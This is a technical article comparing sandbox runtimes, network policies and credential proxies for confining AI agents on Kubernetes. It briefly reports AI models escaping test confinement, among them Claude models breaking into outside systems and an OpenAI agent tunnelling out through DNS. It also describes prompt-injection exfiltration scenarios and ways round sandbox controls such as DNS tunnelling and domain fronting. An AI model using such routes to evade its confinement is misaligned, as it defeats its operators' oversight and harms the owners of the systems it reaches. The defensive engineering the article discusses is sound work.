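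By default, gVisor intercepts system calls with Systrap, which installs a seccomp filter on the agent's processes. The filter turns each system call into a signal that interrupts the process. gVisor's small handler inside the process then writes the call's number and arguments into memory shared with the Sentry, and waits. The Sentry carries out the call and writes back the result, and the process continues. Signals are slow, so where possible gVisor replaces the system call instruction in the program's memory with a jump to its own code. An alternative method uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and works best on physical machines.

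The Sentry can handle many calls from its own records, such as a request for the current process ID. It cannot do this for data.csv, which is on a volume outside the sandbox, so gVisor uses a second process, the Gofer, for such files. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes the original arrangement, in which the Gofer passes the container's file requests to the host. In newer versions, the Gofer gives the Sentry an open handle to each mounted directory at the start, and the Sentry then opens and reads files below it directly.

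The node's kernel still performs Python's read, but the Sentry makes the call, under its own strict seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter allowed 84 host calls. In their heavier test, which started Python 100 times and loaded two large libraries each time, the Sentry used 41 different calls and the runc container used 62. The Sentry still made about 1.3 million host calls, so gVisor reduces the variety of calls that reach the node but not necessarily their number. Exploit code in the sandbox would generally have to take over the Sentry and then find a kernel flaw reachable through the 84 allowed calls.

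The Sentry does not implement all of Linux, so some programs fail or run in a slower mode. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that it rejected io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, and userfaultfd, which lets a program manage its own memory faults. Leaving these out also denies attackers two features they have used against the Linux kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes gVisor as supporting fewer programs than Docker. An operator can't list every program an agent might run, but can at least test the compilers, browsers and databases that users commonly need.

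gVisor does not need hardware virtualisation when it uses Systrap. It therefore runs on ordinary cloud machines, including types that cannot host virtual machines of their own.

Operators can combine gVisor with the restrictions used for ordinary containers. Podala Narasimha's example of a hardened Sandbox uses gVisor with a non-root user, a read-only root file system and no capabilities. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that runsc silently discards a container's AppArmor profile.

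### The same read in a Kata virtual machine

Kata Containers starts a virtual machine for each pod. A virtual machine monitor, a process on the node, creates the machine and its virtual devices. The guest kernel boots, and a small management program inside the machine starts the pod's containers.

When Python calls openat, the processor switches to the guest kernel, which handles the call without interception. If the guest already has data.csv in memory, no request leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise, if Kata supplied the volume as a shared directory, the guest kernel sends a request through a virtual device named virtio-fs to virtiofsd, a process on the node that reads the file and returns the data. If Kata supplied the volume as a virtual disk, the guest kernel runs its own file system and requests blocks of data from the monitor.

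Exploit code in the pod therefore has to get past the guest kernel and then attack whatever connects the guest to the node. That includes the hypervisor (often KVM, which is part of the node's kernel), the monitor and its virtual devices, and virtiofsd where the pod uses it.

The choice of monitor determines much of this remaining surface. QEMU, the oldest monitor that Kata supports, can emulate a wide range of hardware. Amazon wrote Firecracker for its serverless services and gave it only a few devices. Cloud Hypervisor supports more devices than Firecracker, including virtio-fs. Firecracker has no virtio-fs, so Kata must supply container files there as virtual disks, which is less flexible but removes virtiofsd from the attack surface. Firecracker's seccomp filter allowed 55 host calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the lowest limit they measured.

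*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that gives the guest even fewer connections to the host. Each agent job runs in a Firecracker machine without a network card, and all communication goes through a socket device to a program on the host. The first version omits the jailer, a companion program that confines the Firecracker process on the host. An attacker who took over that process would still be restricted by its seccomp filter, but not confined to a separate file tree or an unprivileged user.

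Kata runs most Linux programs without changes because the guest kernel is Linux. Problems are more likely with cluster tools that rely on a pod's processes being on the node. Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS* warns that `kubectl port-forward`, a common debugging command, fails with Kata pods because the kubelet tries to connect to a port on the node, while the agent is listening inside the virtual machine. The guide also tells operators to set explicit processor and memory requests, because these determine the size of the guest. If the guest is too small, its kernel kills processes when memory runs out.

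A virtual machine needs the processor's virtualisation features. Cloud nodes are usually virtual machines already, so the provider must support nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). On AKS, the D-series machines of generations 3 to 5 support it, but the cheaper B-series and most ARM machines do not. OpenShift also offers a class named `kata-remote`, which creates the pod's virtual machine outside the node, so nesting is not needed.

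### What the boundary costs

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time to start a complete container as 0.57 seconds with Docker, 0.68 with gVisor, 1.9 with Kata and 2.4 with Firecracker. The Kata test used KVM and a monitor named Dragonball. The paper proposes a competing system, Edera, so its authors had an interest in showing that rivals were slow, but they timed the whole container start, which is what a user waits for. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker could boot a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds. People still quote that figure, but it leaves out much of the work of starting a container.

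*Nanvix* (2026), which presents another competing system, supports the ranking. On a physical server with 20 Intel cores and 32 GiB of memory, Firecracker 1.12.0 took about 6.5 times as long as gVisor's May 2025 release to start a function for the first time.

If the *Goldilocks Isolation* figures held on its cluster, an agent that uses a fresh sandbox for each of fifty small steps would wait about 5 seconds longer in total with gVisor than with Docker, and 67 seconds longer with Kata. Operators can hide much of this delay by starting sandboxes in advance. Both gVisor and microVM monitors can also restore a saved sandbox instead of starting a new one.

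Operators can use the `overhead` field to estimate how much extra memory and CPU Kata pods will reserve across a cluster. The 120 MiB and quarter core in the manifest above come from an example in the Kubernetes manual. With those values, a thousand idle Kata pods would reserve about 117 GiB and 250 cores on top of what their containers request. These are declared reservations, so operators should measure actual use and adjust them.

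In 2020, Firecracker's developers reported a much lower figure of under 5 MB per virtual machine, but it covers only the monitor. The guest kernel needs memory too, and each guest keeps its own copy of files that ordinary containers could share in the node's memory. gVisor needs a Sentry for each pod, but no guest kernel or fixed block of guest memory.

DeepSeek uses several kinds of sandbox for training agents. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), it mainly uses ordinary containers for software engineering tasks, though it also runs Firecracker. The paper describes Firecracker as providing stronger isolation but using more memory and starting more slowly. A company training its own agents can accept weaker isolation than one that runs code for competing customers on the same nodes.

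Once a sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on how often its code uses the outside kernel. A long calculation makes few system calls and runs at nearly full speed under either design. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents on Kubernetes, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20 to 40% slower. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so their users would hardly notice the added delay.

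A coding agent is a harder case because installing packages or compiling a large project opens thousands of small files, so the time it takes to open a file matters more than the speed of reading it. In 2019, Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin found that opening a file took 216 times as long under gVisor as usual, and a simple system call 2.2 times as long. gVisor's developers have since replaced both the interception method and the file path behind those results, so the figures are out of date, but file opens are still worth measuring before moving a build workload to gVisor.

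With Kata, most system calls stay in the guest and need no interception. The slow operations are those that leave the virtual machine, such as a first read through virtio-fs. Reading the same file again can be fast because the guest may have kept it in memory. A build that touches many new files in a shared directory benefits less from this caching than one that works on a virtual disk.

### Published flaws at each boundary

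The table lists flaws that researchers and maintainers published between late 2024 and July 2026. "Guest" means the virtual machine, and "monitor" means the process that runs it.

| Component | Flaw | Class | Boundary broken | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Error in the encryption interface | Ordinary user to root | Kernel update |
| Linux kernel | CVE-2026-46300 (Fragnesia) | Privilege escalation | Ordinary user to root on the node | Kernel update |
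| runc | CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | Races and unsafe links during mounting | Container to node | Included in runc 1.3.5 |
| gVisor | CVE-2025-2713 | Wrong file permissions at process start | Ordinary user to restricted files in the sandbox | Later gVisor release |
| gVisor | CVE-2024-10026 | Weak hashing | Leaks a local IP address and an identifier for the current boot | Later gVisor release |
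| Kata | CVE-2026-24834 | Writable guest file system | Container to root in the guest | Kata 3.27.0 |
| Kata | CVE-2026-47243 | Missing path restriction in virtiofsd | Root in the guest to files on the node | Kata 3.31.0 |
| Kata | CVE-2026-44210 | Argument injection through pod annotations | Guest to node | Upstream patch |
| Firecracker | CVE-2026-5747 | Out-of-bounds write in a virtual device | Root in the guest to monitor, possibly node | Releases after 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 |
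| Firecracker | CVE-2026-1386 | Unsafe link in the jailer | Overwrites files on the node | Patched release |
| Cloud Hypervisor | CVE-2026-45782 | Use of freed memory in the virtual disk | Guest to node | Patched release |

Copy Fail shows the benefit of a second kernel most clearly. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) lists Linux 4.17 and later as affected, which covered a large share of the world's servers when the flaw became public on 29 April 2026. An attack using the flaw reaches the node's kernel directly from an ordinary container, but only the guest kernel from inside a microVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge that flaws of this kind mostly do not apply to gVisor, because the Sentry does not forward the relevant calls.

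The evidence from Fragnesia is weaker. Google Cloud told customers in a bulletin that clusters using GKE Sandbox, its managed gVisor service, were not affected. But GKE Sandbox requires nodes running Google's Container-Optimized OS, and the bulletin lists those nodes as unaffected even without gVisor, so it doesn't show that gVisor would have stopped an attack.

The runc flaws instead arise because runc prepares the container's file tree with high privileges on the node, where a mistake in handling a path can expose the node's own files. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes such mistakes in how runc mounted special files. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the same class of flaw in runc in 2019 and 2023, and classified 13 of runc's 16 published flaws as escapes. *Bulkhead* (2026), a paper on detecting these flaws automatically, lists a further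 runc flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-41579. These runc flaws do not apply to pods that use gVisor or Kata, which replace runc on the node.

They have also had path mistakes. *Bulkhead* lists two in Kata from 2020. Bombo (2026), of Kata's vulnerability management team, announced another in virtiofsd, which in the affected configuration ran as root with its own sandbox and seccomp filter turned off. The Firecracker jailer flaw also involved an unsafe link. In each case, a privileged program on the host handled a path that less trusted code could influence, so operators reviewing a virtual machine setup should check these helper programs as closely as they check the hypervisor.

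The other Kata flaws broke different boundaries. Lutra Security's *Kata Container to Guest micro VM privilege escalation* (2026) describes one that gave a container root in its guest when Kata used Cloud Hypervisor. The maintainers did not think it affected the host, although they were less sure about one ARM configuration. However, root in the guest was what the virtiofsd flaw required. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) records an escape through pod annotations that Kata accepted by default. Agent code could not normally set these from inside the pod, because annotations are part of the pod object, but a platform that copies its users' metadata into pods could have let those users set them.

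*CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, traces the gVisor permissions flaw to a process that kept root-like rights until it first created another process. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify the flaw as a privilege gain within the sandbox. They found no gVisor escapes in the 24 months they studied, and only one earlier, from 2018.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) states that a user with root in a Firecracker guest could crash the monitor or, if further preconditions are met, potentially run code on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Firecracker had no published escape of this kind before 2026, and they found no published exploit that ran code on the host.

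In 2026 maintainers published flaws in Kata, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor that crossed the boundary to the host, while gVisor's recent flaws did not. This record complicates the common ranking of gVisor's isolation below Kata's. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* both rank gVisor lower because it depends on the host's kernel, but they do so in their reviews of related work and did not test the claim. Their argument is reasonable, since the Sentry is an ordinary host process and a virtual machine has hardware support.

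These numbers are also too small to show that gVisor is safer. More testing finds more flaws, and libkrun, a microVM engine with no public fuzzing programme (automated testing with malformed input), had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat this as a lack of evidence about its safety. Their study did not include Kata.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tried 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. Five were reachable under gVisor, seven in the Firecracker product and 11 in the runc product. A feature reached inside a virtual machine usually belongs to the guest kernel, so an exploit would gain control of the guest and still need a way out. The lower count for gVisor therefore doesn't show that it isolates code better than Firecracker.

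Installing security updates promptly probably matters more than choosing between gVisor and a microVM. For each flaw disclosed during the study's period, the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released a fix the same day, but products built on those engines were sometimes more than a year behind. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of the sandbox service E2B still used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, which is within the range of versions that AWS lists as affected.

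Long-lived agents add to the delay. After a new version of Kata is installed on a node, pods that are already running keep their old guest kernels and virtual machine monitors until somebody restarts them, just as they would keep an old container image.

### Managed services and the decision to use them

GKE supplies gVisor through GKE Sandbox, and AKS and OpenShift supply Kata. On AKS, an administrator creates a group of nodes with an option that makes Azure install the runtime and register its class. The nodes must run Azure Linux, and the virtual machines run on Microsoft's hypervisor instead of KVM. On OpenShift, the administrator sets one field in the template from which users request sandboxes, so developers don't have to change anything. The provider maintains the runtime in these services, though the customer may still have to schedule node upgrades.

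Red Hat advises customers to use Kata whenever a workload runs arbitrary or AI-generated code, or when they can't rule that out. It considers ordinary containers sufficient if access is narrow and every interface is read-only. In its demonstration, malicious code broke out of a standard sandbox but stayed confined under Kata. The vendor prepared this scenario, so it illustrates the design but provides little evidence of how Kata would withstand an attack aimed at Kata.

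Maintainers disagree on which workloads need a sandbox. In a panel discussion reported by Superuser, the OpenInfra community's magazine, Janet Kuo of Google said that agents that run generated code or shell commands need strict sandboxing, while agents that only summarise text may be fine in ordinary containers. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA wanted a sandbox for every workload that its operator does not fully trust, including text summarisers, because injected instructions or a compromised dependency could change what they do.

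Kuo's rule is less demanding, but it requires the operator to know what an agent can run. Even a summariser with no shell may end up running an attacker's code if it opens a malicious document with a faulty parser. For agents that write and run programs, the usual reason to install Agent Sandbox, both rules lead to the same choice.

### Lighter confinement with Sandlock

Some agents run many commands that each last a fraction of a second, so starting a new container or virtual machine for each command would take longer than running it. For this case, Wang and Zheng (2026) present *Sandlock*, a tool that restricts an individual process on the existing kernel and needs no root access, container image or virtual machine.

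Sandlock uses two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock lets a process give up access to files and network ports for itself and its children. Sandlock uses it for rules that the user knows in advance, such as a list of readable directories. A seccomp filter blocks other dangerous system calls and sends a few to a supervisor process, which handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing. When the program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the program cannot pass the check with one address and then switch to another.

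Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to start-up time on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. A simple echo command took about 6 milliseconds in total under Sandlock and 44 times as long under Docker. The start-up figures are medians of 20 runs. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Calls that go through the supervisor are slower, so a small network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Wang and Zheng also list start-up times of roughly 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, but they did not measure either system.

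Fifty commands at 5 milliseconds each would add a quarter of a second. Sandlock can also give each command different permissions, which a pod boundary cannot do for commands in the same container. In a pipeline, for example, the step that reads a private file can run without network access, and the step with network access can receive only what the first step passes on.

Every command still uses the same kernel. Wang and Zheng do not expect Sandlock to withstand attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from several tenants. Their ten security checks confirmed that Sandlock enforced its rules, for example by blocking access to a forbidden file, but did not include attempts to break out. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a cgroup's against deliberate attacks, because the supervisor counts the memory that a program requests through certain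 calls and can miss other growth.

Sandlock is therefore most useful inside a stronger sandbox, where it can separate an agent's commands from one another. But it runs only on Linux 6.12 or later with a recent version of Landlock. It presumably would not run under gVisor, which reports its kernel version as Linux 4.19, and it would not run in the E2B Firecracker guest that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, which had kernel 6.1. A Kata operator who wants both layers needs a guest kernel of 6.12 or later with Landlock enabled.

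### Attacks that need no escape

Code can learn about its neighbours or slow them down without leaving its sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 28 places where a program might read details of the host. The Firecracker product exposed no details, and gVisor exposed the host's total memory and hardware model. The runc product exposed ten details, including disk serial numbers, which could help an attacker recognise that two sandboxes share a machine. The runc product starts containers in privileged mode, so an ordinary pod may expose less.

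Side channels are harder to close. They leak information through effects such as timing or power use, which processes on the same processor can often observe. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude them from their comparison but cite work by Weissman and colleagues on Spectre-type processor attacks against Firecracker. They also cite Dipta and colleagues, who used changes in processor frequency to identify activity in containers, gVisor, Firecracker and even virtual machines with encrypted memory. Giving each tenant separate physical machines removes most of these channels but costs much more.

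A virtual machine also does not hide an agent's data from whoever controls the host. Kaiser pointed out in the panel that the infrastructure's owner can still read a Kata container's memory. Confidential containers, which build on Kata, encrypt that memory using hardware support in the processor.

Resource limits stop a pod from taking more than its share of processor time and memory, but pods also compete for locks in the node's kernel, which let only one task at a time change a shared data structure. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a test in which one program used memory for 80 minutes while up to seven others were added, one every ten minutes. Performance fell under both runc and gVisor as the load grew. gVisor was also slower from the start because it maps memory twice, once from the program to the Sentry and once from the Sentry to the host.

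Firecracker machines stayed steady after an initial slow period because they had already obtained their memory from the host and rarely needed more. This result applies only to memory. Virtual machines on one node still share its disks and network card, so an agent that uses these heavily can slow the others.

No runtime stops an agent from misusing access that the operator granted. If injected instructions make agent-42 delete a branch with its own repository token, the Sentry or the guest kernel processes the resulting system calls correctly. Kata protects secrets on the node and in other pods, but Red Hat lists secrets as protected without that limit. A token in the agent's own pod is inside the virtual machine with the agent's code.

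## Limiting what a sandbox can reach and which credentials it holds

Agent-42 can do harm through its network access and credentials even in a virtual machine that no attacker can escape. If it works on a private repository and holds a token for pushing code there, one injected instruction can make it upload the repository and the token to an attacker's server.

Podala Narasimha adopts a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison and Meta that serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate externally or change state. If any one of the three is missing, an injected instruction can do less. A coding agent can hardly work without untrusted input or access to the code, so its operator mostly has to rely on restricting the network and keeping credentials out of the sandbox.

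### The default network policy

An administrator can store a pod template and its rules in a SandboxTemplate object. Users then get Sandboxes made from it by creating a SandboxClaim object. Unless the template specifies otherwise, the controller also creates a NetworkPolicy for these Sandboxes. It doesn't create one for a Sandbox declared directly, like agent-42 in the earlier manifest.

According to Agent Sandbox's API reference, the default policy accepts incoming traffic only from the Sandbox Router and allows outgoing traffic only to the public internet. The contributor vicentefb (2026), in *feat*, a proposed code change that sets out this default, gives the blocked ranges:

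- 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16, the private ranges that most clusters use for nodes, pods and Services.
- 169.254.0.0/16, which includes the cloud metadata server at 169.254.169.254. Programs on a cloud machine can ask this server about the machine and often get credentials for its cloud identity.
- fc00::/7, the private range of IPv6.

The cluster's DNS server normally has a private address, so the policy blocks it too. vicentefb's change therefore points the pods to public DNS servers run by Google and Cloudflare. A sandbox can look up pypi.org but not the name of an internal database. Agents under this policy also cannot find or contact each other, although the Kubernetes project promised in its March post that they could.

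A reviewer pointed out that some clusters give pods or Services addresses outside the blocked ranges, and vicentefb replied that administrators of those clusters can write their own rules. The default policy also doesn't block the metadata services at 100.100.100.200 and 168.63.129.16, which Alibaba Cloud and Azure use. Ghosh's Tracekit Box refuses connections to both. The default policy also lets a sandbox connect to the cluster's own API server if that server has a public address, as it does on many managed clusters. What the sandbox can do there depends on its credentials.

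All sandboxes created from the same template share one policy. The controller labels each pod with a hash of the template's name, and the policy applies to every pod with that label. A thousand sandboxes therefore need only one policy object, which reduces the load on the API server. When an administrator changes the rules, the network plugin also applies them to running sandboxes, whereas a new image takes effect only in pods created later. An administrator who discovers an attack can therefore cut off all of a template's sandboxes with one edit.

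This arrangement depends on the labels being right. While working on the change, vicentefb found that pods in the warm pool had a different label from the one the policy selected, so the policy didn't protect them. A shared policy also prevents some uses. One reviewer's system gave each sandbox its own policy to turn internet access on and off individually. Ordinary Kubernetes policies can only add permissions, so an extra policy could give one sandbox more access than the shared policy but not less. An administrator can create a second, stricter template, or set `networkPolicyManagement` to `Unmanaged` and manage all the rules with other software. In `Unmanaged` mode the controller creates no policy, so the sandboxes' network access is unrestricted unless someone writes one.

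All of this depends on a network plugin that enforces network policies. An administrator can check enforcement by starting two sandboxes and trying to connect from one to the other and to the metadata server.

Defaults also differ between platforms. In *sandbox network isolation*, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, requires the "strict" level for cybersecurity evaluations. But an evaluation that sets no level runs at "standard" unless the platform's operator has changed the default. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

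### Custom rules and a mistake in an example

If a template has its own `networkPolicy` block, those rules replace the default entirely. An empty list of incoming or outgoing rules blocks all traffic in that direction, so an administrator who writes only outgoing rules also blocks traffic from the router. Helper containers in the pod that listen on their own ports, such as monitoring agents, need incoming rules too, or their health checks may fail.

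The custom policy in Agent Sandbox's guide for AKS allows outgoing traffic on port 53 for DNS and port 443 for HTTPS without naming a destination, which Kubernetes treats as allowing every destination. Sandboxes can therefore connect to port 443 on any address, including private addresses that the default policy would have blocked. The API server and many internal services listen on that port, although the guide says that the policy stops sandboxes from reaching the API server or other services in the cluster. The incoming rules do keep one user's sandbox from connecting to another's.

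### DNS-only access and filtering proxies

The default policy protects the cluster's internal network better than it protects the user's data, because hostile code can still send that data to any public server and download more attack tools. An earlier version of vicentefb's change allowed only DNS. The next version allowed internet access but blocked the cluster's DNS server, and one reviewer warned that users would paste in allow-all rules if their sandboxes could not resolve any domain. Another reviewer worried more about a default that left every agent open, since users must explicitly override a strict one.

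Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a stricter template that allows only outgoing DNS. A sandbox made from it cannot install packages or call a hosted model. The template suits code execution for an agent whose model loop runs elsewhere and needs only the result.

Code in a sandbox can also send data out through DNS. It can encode a password in a subdomain of the attacker's domain and then look that name up. The DNS server forwards the query on to the attacker's name server, which records it. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent in a training sandbox that reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, because the sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS. To prevent this, an operator can turn off DNS and use the `hostAliases` field to put the few necessary names in the pod's hosts file. Another template in the quickstart uses this field to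 reach a private model server.

Most coding agents need some of the internet, such as a package index and a code host. A standard NetworkPolicy can list IP ranges but not domain names, and a large site's addresses change. Podala Narasimha compares the support for name-based rules on managed services:

- GKE has a resource for them, with a limit of 50 resolved addresses per name.
- AKS sells them as an add-on, and Microsoft warns that performance may fall above about 1,000 requests a second per pod.
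- Amazon's EKS does not support them in its standard network plugin, so operators need a different plugin, such as Cilium, or a proxy.

A filtering proxy can check more than the name. In Tracekit Box, where the virtual machine has no network card, every connection goes through a proxy on the host:

1. The sandbox asks the proxy to connect to a named host and port.
2. The proxy compares the name with a list of allowed hosts. If the host is not on the list, a person has up to two minutes to approve the connection.
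3. The proxy looks up the name itself and refuses private, local and metadata addresses. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker's DNS server cannot give a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection.
4. For HTTPS, the proxy compares the server name at the start of the encrypted connection with the name in the request, and refuses the connection if they differ.

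Tracekit Box runs on one host outside Kubernetes. On a cluster, an administrator can run the proxy in its own pod and allow sandboxes to connect to nothing else:

```yaml
networkPolicy:
  ingress:
  - ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 8080}]
    from: [{podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: sandbox-router}}}]
  egress:
  - ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 3128}]
    to: [{podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: egress-proxy}}}]
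```

The proxy looks up outside names, so the sandbox needs no DNS beyond a hosts-file entry for the proxy.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that its sandbox proxy by default relies on the hostname the client supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Code could therefore get around the hostname check with domain fronting, in which the visible part of a connection contains an allowed hostname and the encrypted request inside contains a different one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect this, but only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate.

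An allowlist cannot stop an attacker from receiving data through an allowed site, even if every destination is checked perfectly. If the list includes a public code host, injected code can push the repository to the attacker's account there, using a token supplied in the injected instruction. Ghosh notes that a host that fetches pages or packages on request, such as the public Go module proxy, can also pass data on. An agent that calls a model provider must have the provider's server on its list, and that server receives whatever is in the agent's context.

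Podala Narasimha recommends giving sandboxes no external access by default, and requiring an inspecting proxy and human approval for tasks that need access. That would slow everyday coding work, so allowing access to a short list of package indexes and code hosts is a reasonable compromise. Agent Sandbox's default is too open for sandboxes that hold private data.

### The router and the other trust boundaries

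The default policy lets the Sandbox Router reach every sandbox made from the template, so anyone who can send requests through the router can reach them too. Agent Sandbox's *Python Client* describes a setup for outside callers in which traffic goes from a cloud load balancer to the router and then to the pod. The caller names the target sandbox in a header.

The router therefore has to authenticate its callers. The AKS example turns authentication off and puts the router on a public address, and the guide warns that anyone who finds the address can use the router as an open proxy into the sandboxes. For real deployments, the guide tells operators to set a secret token that callers send with each request, but the example's Go client does not support this yet.

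A shared token proves that a caller may use the router, but not which sandboxes the caller may reach. If Alice's program has the token, it can put the name of Bob's sandbox in the header. The guide also warns against relying on its `X-Owner` header, which any caller can fill in. A service with several customers needs another program in front of the router that checks who owns each sandbox and never gives callers the token. The router must also remove the token before it forwards a request, because hostile code that received it could use it to reach other sandboxes.

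The network policy uses the label `app: sandbox-router` to identify the router. Anyone with permission to create pods in the same Kubernetes namespace can start one with that label and connect to the sandboxes. Users who can only create SandboxClaims cannot do this, because they may add labels to their pods only under approved prefixes, by default `sandbox.users.io`.

Agent Sandbox's overview refers readers to a separate document, Threat Model, for the project's trust boundaries and mitigations. The overview and API reference also make several boundaries clear:

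- The sandbox runtime separates the code from the node.
- The network plugin separates a sandbox from other pods and the internal network, following the policy that the controller creates.
- The router, or a gateway that replaces it, separates outside callers from the sandboxes.
- The template separates users from administrators. A user's claim names a warm pool and cannot choose the image or runtime. By default it also cannot add volumes or environment variables.

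The separation between users and administrators disappears if users may also create Sandbox objects directly, because a Sandbox accepts any pod specification.

### Tokens and keys inside the sandbox

In an ordinary pod, code can read the service account token from a file under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io`, and the harm it can do with the token depends on the account's roles. With permission to read Secrets (the Kubernetes objects that hold passwords and keys), the code can collect other programs' credentials. With permission for `pods/exec`, it can run commands in other agents' pods. These commands travel through the API server and the kubelet, so a NetworkPolicy between the two pods does not stop them. Podala Narasimha would withhold both permissions from every agent.

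For Sandboxes made from a template, the controller sets `automountServiceAccountToken` to false unless the template specifies a value. This stops the service account token from being mounted automatically, but a pod specification can still request one through a projected volume, which collects tokens and other data in one directory.

The setting has no effect on other secrets. In the AKS example, each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine and accepts traffic only from the router. But the template puts the model provider's API key in every agent's environment. Any code the agent runs may be able to read the key, and could then send it to an attacker because the outgoing rules open port 443 to every address. All the users' agents share that key, so one compromised sandbox exposes it for everyone.

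Credentials can also end up in unexpected places. Cloudflare, which runs code sandboxes on its own network, gives the example of a token in the URL used to clone a Git repository. Git saves the URL in the repository's `.git/config` file, where any package that the project's tests load can read the token.

Cloud workload identity, such as Amazon's IRSA, replaces long-lived cloud keys with temporary credentials for one role. EKS, AKS and GKE all support it. A stolen credential soon expires, and the provider's logs show which identity obtained it. Hostile code in a running sandbox can still request new credentials, just as the agent can, so the role should permit only what the agent needs. Podala Narasimha adds that the platform team should control the link between service account and role. Otherwise an agent that can edit its own service account might give itself a more powerful role.

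On GKE, pods get workload identity credentials through the metadata server. The default network policy blocks that server, so an administrator who wants to use workload identity has to allow its address.

### Credentials that stay outside

A sandbox does not need to hold a credential in order to use it. In Tracekit Box, agent code sees only a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real value:

1. The agent sends an HTTPS request to a code host, with the placeholder where the token belongs.
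2. The proxy decrypts the request, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts.
3. If the host and header match those the operator chose for this secret, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request over its own encrypted connection.
4. If the host repeats the token in its response, the proxy removes it before passing the response to the sandbox.

The real token therefore never enters the virtual machine, and a snapshot of the machine's memory cannot contain it. Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware virtualisation. In one, the proxy inserted a secret for the right host and blocked it in the wrong header. Automated testing with malformed input also led to nine findings, which the developers fixed. These are the developers' own tests, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but are weaker evidence of how it would withstand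 a determined attacker.

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a similar design for agents that run in GitHub Actions, its automation service. The agent's container holds no secrets. A separate proxy adds the model provider's token, and a gateway in another container holds the credentials for the agent's tools. GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between limiting access and giving coding agents the broad access they need to compilers, scripts and repository files. It gives the agent a read-only view of the host's files and covers selected paths with empty directories.

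Agent Sandbox's API has fields for network rules and token mounting but none for a credential proxy, so users have to run one separately and make sure sandboxes cannot bypass it.

These proxies stop code from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. If injected instructions tell agent-42 to delete a branch, the proxy adds the token to that request as it would to any other. GitHub's example is an agent that floods a repository with pointless issues and pull requests. To prevent this, GitHub lets the agent read from the repository but only queue its changes. After the agent exits, a fixed program discards any kind of change the workflow's author did not allow, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. The drawback is that the agent cannot see or respond to the effects of its changes during the run.

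### Rejecting unsafe Sandboxes before they start

An operator can forget any of these settings, but Kubernetes can catch some omissions at admission, when the API server checks an object's contents before storing it. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is an example set of rules for this step and needs Kubernetes 1.30 or later.

| Group | What the policy requires | What this prevents |
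|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The gVisor class, with the scheduling settings for GKE's gVisor nodes | Starting on the node's shared kernel |
| Host namespaces | No access to the node's network, processes or inter-process communication, and no use of its ports | Bypassing network rules, or seeing and signalling the node's processes |
| Volumes and tokens | No directories from the node, no automatic token, and no tokens or certificates from projected volumes | Reaching the node's files or authenticating to the API server |
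| Privileges | A non-root user, no privileged containers, no Linux capabilities, no kernel parameter changes and the usual restrictions on /proc | Using device access or root powers to attack the node |
| Resource limits | A CPU and a memory limit for every container | Starving other pods on the node |

The manifest for agent-42 in the earlier section would fail these checks. It selects gVisor and turns off the token, but it sets no resource limits, does not drop capabilities and does not require a non-root user.

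In one of the project's test manifests, the main container follows the rules on privileges and limits, but an init container, which runs before the main one starts, has `privileged: true`. A policy that checked only the main containers would accept this manifest. The example policy combines main containers, init containers and temporary debugging containers into one list and checks them all, so the API server rejects the whole Sandbox before any pod exists.

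The project's automated tests submit one valid Sandbox and 17 that each break a rule, and the API server returns the expected response each time. The tests check the wording of the rules and do not run hostile code.

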